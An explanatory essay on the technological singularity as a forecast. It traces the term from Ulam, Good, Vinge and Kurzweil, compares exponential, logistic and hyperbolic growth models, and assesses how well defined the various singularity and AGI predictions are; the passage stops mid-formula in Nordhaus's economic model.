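# The technological singularity as a prediction, and what exponential models of progress can support

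## Where the idea comes from and the growth curves it relies on

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology. In most versions, the break comes when machines, or people joined to machines, become more intelligent than any human being is now, and progress then becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. Some writers emphasize the general acceleration of technology, others machine intelligence, and others our inability to foresee anything beyond the break. The idea began among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer named it in the 1980s. Its supporters often back it with growth curves. They point out that computing power has grown by a steady or rising percentage for decades, and that a few more decades of the same growth would lead to numbers far outside human experience. How much such curves can support depends on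 the kind of curve, so the history below includes some elementary mathematics.

### The history of the term

Histories of the term usually start with Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*, published the year after the death of his fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage is Ulam's paraphrase of a talk between friends. It gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines. It directly follows a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might one day stop caring about abstract science. Ulam also briefly described von Neumann's record as a forecaster. Most of his guesses about the events leading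 to the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

The British statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument includes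 no growth curve and does not specify how much each generation of machines improves on the last or how long each improvement takes.

The phrase "technological singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used it at a panel discussion in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. He complained that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

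Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He admitted that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years already, so he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the timing largely on one curve, the steady improvement of computer hardware. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential and believed that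 without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the idea much more closely to growth curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so progress accelerates. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. He defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes it as a future period in which technological change transforms human life irreversibly.

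### What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The simplest kind appears in

f(t) = 1/(T − t),

where t is the time and T is some fixed date. Ten years before T the function has the value 0.1. One year before T it has the value 1, a tenth of a year before T it has the value 10, and about nine hours before T it has the value 1,000. At T itself the formula requires a division by zero and gives no value at all. For any number, however large, there is a moment before T at which the function passes it. A point in time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity in this way is a finite-time singularity.

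Some growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date T. If someone fits such a formula to the size of an economy, it must stop describing the economy by T, since no economy is infinite. The formula contains no information about what happens instead.

The main writers on the technological singularity did not predict that anything would become infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the word by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, some regularity breaks down at a singularity, but nothing need become infinite. In physics, the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Kurzweil wrote in 2001, and again in 2005, that growth rates would remain finite, though extraordinarily large, and that the break would exist only from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains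 that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Their objection is sound against a literal infinity but does not affect Good's or Vinge's claims.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic axis

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change in a unit of time. An economy that goes from 100 to 102 in a year has grown at 2% a year, and so has one that goes from 5,000 to 5,100. Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, puts the same thing another way: the increase is always proportional to what is already there. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows at the rate g, its size after t years is

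x(t) = x₀ × (1 + g)^t.

Under exponential growth, a quantity takes the same time to double at every stage. This doubling time is log 2 / log(1 + g) periods, where g is the growth rate per period. For small growth rates, it is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

A quantity that grows 2% a year doubles every 35 years. A century allows a little under three doublings, so the quantity ends up about 7 times as large. Felten's examples range from a bank account growing at 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, to the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows about 60% a year. Over fifty years at that rate, capacity would double 33 times and grow roughly ten-billion-fold. Both examples are exponential, so calling growth exponential doesn't specify how fast it is.

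In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant while the yearly additions get larger. An economy of 100 that grows 2% a year adds 2 in the first year and about 14 in the hundredth. People who describe progress as accelerating may mean that the additions are getting larger or that the percentage is rising, and only a rising percentage is faster than exponential. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann mentions "ever accelerating progress" but does not make clear which of the two von Neumann meant. Kurzweil nevertheless credits von Neumann with observing that human progress is exponential, which is more than the obituary supports.

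Kurzweil's figure of twenty thousand years of progress comes from the same arithmetic. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it is 1,024 times today's rate after a century. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20,460 years of progress at today's rate, while adding up the smooth curve gives about 14,800. Either total is close enough for a claim about orders of magnitude. Whether progress has a rate that can double is harder to establish than the arithmetic.

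A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth easy to recognise. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking the logarithm of the formula above gives

log x(t) = log x₀ + t × log(1 + g).

The right-hand side is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each year, which is the equation of a straight line. In the 2% example, the quantity grows from 100 to 724 in the first century and from 724 to 5,248 in the second. Both steps multiply it by 7.24, so they cover the same height on the axis. A steeper line means a higher growth rate, so the line bends upwards when the rate rises and downwards when it falls.

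Kurzweil used such a chart to claim that computing power had grown faster than exponentially. He plotted the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted $1,000 bought for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so it has no built-in "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to bend, but the date of the bend depends on the vertical scale. It comes much later on an axis that runs to 1,000,000 than on one that runs to 1,000. A knee could still be real as the size at which a technology begins to matter to people, but finding that size requires facts about the technology and its users.

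### Two other curves

Logistic growth starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, forming a stretched S. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, slowly at first, but the absolute growth per year rises until the quantity reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then shrinks. On a logarithmic axis, the curve starts nearly straight and gradually flattens. The model suits anything that uses up a limited supply. Sandberg gives the example of knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to make.

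Hyperbolic growth follows a power law that goes to infinity at a finite time T, called a finite-time singularity. In the simplest case, 1/(T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The growth rate of a hyperbolic curve rises without limit, so the curve bends up towards the vertical even on a logarithmic axis. Models of the human past produce this shape when more people make more inventions and more inventions support more people. Hyperbolic growth is one form of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. Some other forms never reach a singularity.

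The table shows three quantities that all start at 100 and grow by about 2% in the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve reaches its singularity in year 50.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 162 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 213 | 221 | 500 |
| 49 | 248 | 264 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 506 | 724 | no value |
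| 200 | 904 | 5,248 | no value |

After ten years the three quantities are within about 3% of one another, and would be hard to tell apart in real data with ordinary measurement error. The logistic and exponential curves are still close after 49 years, even though only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

Choosing between such curves requires knowing what the curve is supposed to show. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", and Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on machine intelligence, sorts the main ones into three schools whose strongest claims tend to contradict one another. The first question is therefore what a given version predicts. The second is whether production and technology have grown exponentially or along one of the other curves. The third is what would follow for human life if that growth continued.

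## The different claims called "the singularity"

Someone who forecasts a singularity may mean that technology will keep growing exponentially, that a machine will become more intelligent than any person, or that nobody today can know what happens after a certain point. Any of these could come true without the others, and evidence for one may not support the others. Sandberg grouped the meanings he found in the literature into nine categories and named people who hold them.

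### Nine meanings

Four of the nine concern the growth of technology. Accelerating change is exponential or superexponential growth in technology, together with the economic growth and social change linked to it. Self-improving technology adds a cause, which is that better technology lets people develop the next technology faster. Infinite progress is a finite-time singularity in the rate of progress in some field. Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find that plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory a collapsing universe reaches an infinite state of information at its last moment. The last of the four, used by the physicist Theodore Modis among others, is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where growth stops accelerating.

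Two meanings of "the singularity" concern intelligence. One is Good's intelligence explosion, and the other is the emergence of superintelligence, which requires only that a mind well above the human level come to exist, by whatever route.

Sandberg uses a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, to show that superintelligence could emerge without any acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nearly all people score between 95 and 105 on an intelligence scale, and that machines start at 10 and gain one point a year. The machines stay below nearly everyone for 85 years, then pass through the human range in ten and keep improving at the same pace. People who judged the machines only by comparison with themselves would report a sudden leap, although the machines' progress had been linear.

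The other three meanings are the prediction horizon, the phase transition and the complexity disaster. Beyond a prediction horizon, an idea Sandberg attributes to Vinge, rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when cells joined into multicellular organisms or animals formed societies. Artificial intelligences succeeding humanity would be a future example. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection increases both the benefits and the instability of a system until there is a crisis, after which the system has to behave differently.

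Sandberg also distinguishes a local singularity, which is a leap in the abilities of one system or small group, from a global one, which changes the whole economy. Either may run at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Writers also disagree over whether the important thing is a single event, its uniqueness in history, the process that leads to it or the long trend behind it. So of two people who both expect an intelligence explosion, one may have in mind a single laboratory over a few days and the other the world economy over several decades.

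### Three schools and their strong claims

Sandberg finds three main groupings among the nine, which match the schools Yudkowsky had described: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon (his name for the prediction horizon) and the Intelligence Explosion. Yudkowsky gives each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that people's intuitions about change are linear, so they expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

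The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess at its level.

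The Intelligence Explosion school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single initial improvement leads to about ten in total and the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains about 117. These figures don't specify how long a round takes. Yudkowsky addresses this separately, claiming that progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The result would be minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before the process met physical limits.

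According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody can make such predictions, because they would require outguessing a superhuman mind. Under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the predictions are too low, because progress would speed up once machines took it over. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's estimate of twenty thousand years of progress in this century, because it includes decades in which he expects machines to be more intelligent than people.

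Vinge avoids this contradiction by using the hardware trend only until superhuman intelligence arrives and the prediction horizon only after that. The hardware trend can therefore give at most a date for the arrival, and it can't describe what follows.

The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other. If the future beyond a superhuman machine is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that machines will rapidly become far more intelligent. A defender of the Event Horizon view could reply that only the details are unpredictable. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win. This reply is reasonable, but it abandons the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

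Yudkowsky complains about writers who mash the three schools into "Singularity paste". This is misleading because evidence for one school then seems to support all of them. A chart of falling computer prices is evidence for smooth growth, but it does little to show that a superhuman machine would improve itself or that its actions would be unforeseeable. Yudkowsky also objects to defining the singularity as an inflection point, the time when technology develops fastest, because the definition gives no premises or consequences that would make that time interesting.

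### Three imagined histories

The differences are easier to see when the definitions are applied to particular cases. Imagine three versions of the next hundred years.

- **Steady growth.** Technology and the economy grow by 2% a year for a century and end up about seven times as large. People remain in charge, and nobody builds a machine more intelligent than a human being.
- **A superhuman machine with ordinary growth.** Engineers build a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual task. Perhaps because it is expensive to run, or because experiments still take time, the economy and the machine's own abilities continue to grow by 2% a year.
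- **A ten-year surge.** After a long period of 2% growth, technological capacity rises a thousandfold in ten years and then levels off. The cause of the surge is left open.

The table applies Sandberg's nine meanings to each history.

| Meaning | Steady growth | Superhuman machine, ordinary growth | Ten-year surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes | Yes | Yes, early in the surge |
| Self-improving technology | If better tools caused the growth | If better tools caused the growth | If better tools caused the surge |
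| Intelligence explosion | No | No | If machines improving machines caused it |
| Emergence of superintelligence | No | Yes | If a superhuman machine appeared |
| Prediction horizon | No | Yes, on the strong claim | If nobody could have foreseen what followed |
| Phase transition | No | If machines took over from people | If a new form of organisation appeared |
| Complexity disaster | No | No | If instability ended the surge |
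| Inflection point | No | No | Yes |
| Infinite progress | No | No | No |

Sandberg's wording of the "accelerating change" definition includes plain exponential growth, so a century of steady growth without any break qualifies as a singularity if the definition is read literally. Kurzweil's definition is narrower because it requires change rapid and profound enough to rupture human history. A sevenfold increase over a hundred years hardly does that. But Kurzweil gives no growth rate at which a rupture begins, so readers could disagree about whether growth of 5% or 10% a year would qualify.

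The definitions differ most when a superhuman machine is built but economic growth stays ordinary. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Sandberg cites, defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", so in this case it happens on the day the machine first works. Good would have been wrong, since the intelligence explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow does not happen. The case is also awkward for Vinge, because the event he was waiting for takes place, yet an economist who extended the old growth trend would have forecast output correctly for the rest of the century. A defender of the prediction horizon could answer that the economist was lucky and had no way of knowing that the trend would hold. Whether a future was predictable depends on what people could have known beforehand, so we can't settle the question only by looking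 at what later happened.

Many people would probably call the ten-year surge a singularity. At the old rate of 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 350 years, so each year of the surge contains, on average, about 35 years of the old growth. The surge could still count as an intelligence explosion despite levelling off, since Yudkowsky's strong claim also has the process ending at physical limits. But six of the nine answers in that column depend on facts that a growth curve doesn't show, such as what caused the surge or who was in charge afterwards. A perfect record of the curve would directly establish only that growth had accelerated, passed an inflection point and remained finite.

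### Whether to keep the word

Some critics would drop the term because it has so many meanings. The philosophical case for doing so is a trilemma, in which "technological singularity" has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all. In the literal sense, some quantity goes to infinity, which happens in equations but probably never in nature. For example, a simple formula for water running down a drain gives an infinite speed at the centre, which real water never reaches. In the metaphorical sense, the singularity is a radical upheaval caused by technology, and the available data do not show that one is coming. If the term has no sense, forecasts that use it are meaningless. Critics also object that the usual definitions replace one obscure term with another, such as "superhuman" or "intelligence explosion".

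The trilemma works well against anyone who switches between the literal and metaphorical senses, using an equation that goes to infinity to make a vague upheaval look certain. It is less convincing as a reason to reject every claim made under the name. "Someone will build a machine that outperforms all people at designing computers" involves neither an infinity nor a metaphor, and it is meaningful even if the data do not settle whether it is true. The trilemma therefore supports replacing the word "singularity" with the specific claim the speaker has in mind and judging each claim separately.

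Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, by contrast, deliberately adopts the literal sense. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. He finds the weak definition ambiguous because its date depends on how one measures the two intelligences. The estimates he cites for the computing speed of the human brain run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. If computers double in speed every 18 months, as he assumes, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest delays the date when they overtake the brain by about 57 years. The strong definition needs no agreed threshold, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold.

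The strong definition is mathematically clear, but the date of the singularity it describes is still ambiguous. In Kendiukhov's basic model, the infinity comes about two years after machines match human intelligence, whatever the human level is, so the 57-year uncertainty about the crossing point carries over in full to the strong singularity. He also claims that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it. This is true of definitions that set a level for machines to reach, but not of the inflection point, since a curve that climbs to infinity never levels off.

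The other weakness is that almost nobody expects the infinity to occur, and Kendiukhov accepts that machines can't reach it in practice. He defends it as an approximation and quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat such singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is a reasonable use of a model. Sandberg similarly argues that an equation with a finite-time singularity may describe growth well for a while even though it must fail before the end. But the definition is then no longer exact, because it predicts a change of regime around a certain date and someone still has to specify what would count as one.

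### Usage in 2026

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that people commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, even when growth is only exponential and has no mathematical singularity. The researchers think friction usually slows hyperbolic growth in finite systems long before the infinite point and turns it into an S-curve, though nobody knows where that would happen for AI research.

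The same report informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a higher bar than Kendiukhov's weak definition, which only requires a machine to exceed human intelligence, so the two definitions could give dates years apart for the same event. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that human-level AI would bring a single large step change, and think a series of transformative changes may be a better description. In Sandberg's terms, their view is closer to the singularity as a process than as an event.

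"Intelligence explosion" has become the more precise of the two expressions. On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the subject. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme and that its authors wrote in a personal capacity. The summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The fuller definition, which HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* relays from the Guardian, also requires AI itself to drive the acceleration.

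This definition begins with the automation of one activity, AI research, whereas Good began with a machine superior in every intellectual activity. Only thousands of people now do AI research at the frontier, and copies of a capable AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. Unlike Good's, the new definition gives a rough speed. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in some of the models behind it, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's advance at the present pace takes about five weeks. The definition does not specify how long the acceleration lasts, so the ten-year surge would qualify if AI had driven it and AI progress had sped up as much as technology in general.

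Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the authors call the explosion far from certain, and that limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent it. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) adds that they think it has not yet begun, although the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point.

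Other writers use the phrase more loosely. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies it to any feedback loop in which AI builds better AI and progress becomes "very fast", and distinguishes three such loops. In the classic one, AI improves AI software. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi observed in November 2026 that some people who debate when transformative AI will arrive mean a system that can fully automate AI research, while others mean one that can do every digital task.

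A dispute from the same month shows how much the definition matters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Days into November, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had published the results of an 11-week stay at Anthropic by four of its researchers. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the figure. Even if it is right, two years of progress would now take one, which is an AI-driven acceleration but falls well short of compressing years into months. The figure is also based on scores on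 well-specified tests, which could rise twice as fast without machines improving twice as fast at open-ended research.

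## What makes a prediction well defined, and which singularity forecasts qualify

Some singularity forecasts are harder to check than others because they either give a date for a vague event or describe an event fairly well without giving a date. The economist William Nordhaus produced one of the more definite versions by treating the singularity as a rise in economic growth that would appear in ordinary statistics.

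### The criteria and the clairvoyance test

A well-defined prediction has a quantity, a threshold, a time interval, a rule for deciding the outcome, and a possible observation that would count against it, although a prediction of a plain event, such as a first landing on Mars, needs no numerical threshold. The prediction "World output will grow by more than 20% in at least one calendar year before 2050, according to the World Bank" has all five. The quantity is the annual growth of world output, the threshold is 20%, the interval ends on 31 December 2049, and the World Bank's figures decide the outcome. If those figures never exceeded 20% through 2049, that would count against the prediction. Without the interval, growth could stay at 3% for a thousand years and a supporter could still say that the surge was coming. If the prediction didn't specify the World Bank, one agency might report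 19% and another 21%, and nobody would know which figure to use.

Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, check the wording of predictions with the clairvoyance test, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University made popular. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including every measurement and published figure, but will not make judgements. A prediction passes if the clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what it means. The World Bank example passes. "Technology will transform human life in the 2040s" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much change counts as a transformation.

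A prediction can be well defined and still have no chance of coming true. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a formula that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The prediction is well defined because a clairvoyant could say whether the population will become infinite that day, but it will not.

Many forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that counts against the forecast but doesn't prove it wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so good forecasters demonstrate theirs over dozens or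 hundreds of questions. Nobody can build such a record on singularities, because by most definitions there would be no more than one.

### The forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's main claim was that if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. No observation can count against this claim until someone builds the machine. Even then, a defender could say that the explosion had not started yet, because Good set no limit on how long it might take. A checkable version would need a number and a deadline. An example is the claim that within five years of the first such machine, its successors will solve a fixed set of design problems ten times faster than it did. Good's original claim is still meaningful, and people can argue about whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

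Good's other claim, that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, is much better defined. It had an event, a deadline and a probability above one half. Its threshold was vague, but a vague threshold is a problem only when the actual result is close to it. In 2000 no computer was anywhere near ultraintelligence, so everyone could agree on the outcome.

Vinge's 1993 forecast contains three claims with different outcomes. The abstract of his paper begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body of the paper, he also expected superhuman intelligence to be created within those thirty years, which is a different claim from having the means to create it. He then added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

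The thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Few people would have called GPT-4 more intelligent than human beings in general, so the claim that superhuman intelligence would be created by then did not come true. The claim that the means to create it would exist by then is harder to judge. Someone who thinks that larger versions of the 2023 systems will eventually surpass people could say that the means already existed, so a clairvoyant would have to ask what "means" covers. The lower end of the window was right, since no such event occurred before 2005, and the upper end remains open until the end of 2030.

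Vinge also gave no probability. If "surprised" means he saw a 5% chance of an outcome outside the window, a miss would count heavily against him. If it means 30%, a miss would count much less.

The event he predicted is also ambiguous, partly because he allowed for so many routes to it. One was closer cooperation between people and computers, and he thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, it arrived before the period he forecast. A stricter reading requires what he called "strong superhumanity", something beyond a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

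Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, the performance of computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". This forecast can be tested, although it has no numerical threshold. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, judged that chips may have gained speed more slowly over the previous decade, but that parallel computing and better software appeared to have made up for it. Performance therefore did not clearly level off. This result does not refute Vinge's forecast, but it does little to confirm it, since hardware could go on improving for decades without producing a superhuman mind.

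His date also depended on how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others suspected a gap of as much as ten. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they close a gap of three orders of magnitude in about 15 years and one of ten in about 50. With the larger gap, computers would match the brain around 2042, well after the window ends.

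According to Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil's 2005 book put the singularity in 2045. He wrote that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful" than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Nobody has a unit for adding up the intelligence of everyone alive, so the forecast has a date but no measurable threshold.

Kurzweil was counting calculations. He assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and rounded the population up to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ a second for all of humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. That is a billion times $1,000, so the year's new computers would perform a billion times as many calculations a second as all human brains.

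Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 comes close to passing the clairvoyance test as a forecast about the price of computing and the money spent on it, but not as a forecast about intelligence. If one brain performs 10²⁵ operations a second, the highest of Kendiukhov's estimates, the computers Kurzweil expected in 2045 would only equal all human brains combined, not exceed them by a factor of a billion. Computing could also reach the predicted level by 2045 without the rupture in human history that Kurzweil's definition requires.

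Kurzweil kept the date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a *Guardian* interview that June, however, he spoke of expanding intelligence "a millionfold by 2045", where his earlier figure was a billion. The comparison also appears to have changed, from the intelligence of all humanity to that of people who merge with their machines. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years, so someone checking in 2045 could find that one version had come true and the other was still a decade away. Only the date has stayed fixed, so it would be hard to establish in 2045 that the prediction had failed unless the world had changed very little.

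### GPT-6 Astra and the questions forecasters ask instead

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people soon disagreed about whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. Part of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models and said it was not claiming that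 Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

Suppose everyone had agreed beforehand that a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-3 would count as AGI. They still could not have settled whether a system had reached it, because the score depends on the harness and they had no rule for choosing one. Such a rule would have let them settle the score separately from what "AGI" means, though people could still have doubted that the puzzles measure general intelligence.

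Forecasting platforms deal with this by replacing the large event with a narrower one. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public, has a question about the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test in writing, resolve ambiguous pronouns in difficult sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. A stricter question about the first general AI system includes a physical task, assembling a model car from instructions. Both lists come much closer to passing the clairvoyance test than the word "AGI" does. In July 2026 the forecast was August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strict one, so the choice of list moves the date by about four years.

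But a system could pass every test on a list and still fail at most jobs. The question could also stay open after a system far exceeded the list's requirements, if nobody had tested it on an old video game that the list includes. Neither list covers what happens afterwards, so a correct forecast of either date would not show whether Good's intelligence explosion or Vinge's unpredictability would follow.

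The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, tried another solution. In 2026 it asked for the chance that most of its expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. A clairvoyant who knew how the panel would vote could answer that question without knowing what AGI is. But the question is now about experts' opinions, and their standards may rise as machines improve.

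### Nordhaus's economic singularity

Nordhaus first circulated his paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021. He defined the singularity as the point at which rapid growth in information technology and artificial intelligence crosses "some boundary", after which improvements cascade through the economy and economic growth rises rapidly. The 2017 revision sets the boundary at the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years.

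Whether cheaper computing produces such growth depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs that every good requires, such as labour, energy and materials, which Nordhaus calls "stuff". Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, then for each hour of labour firms use about 1.25% more computing and spend about 0.25% more on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more and spend about 0.5% less.

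If the elasticity stays above one, spending shifts steadily towards computers as they get cheaper, and the fastest-improving input comes to dominate production. If it stays below one, computers become so cheap that further improvements hardly matter, and growth slows towards the rate of the slowly improving inputs. If it is exactly one, spending shares stay constant and growth eventually settles at a constant rate.

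In Nordhaus's model with an elasticity above one, output in the end depends on information capital alone. Its growth rate at time t is then

g(t) = h + a × eʰᵗ,

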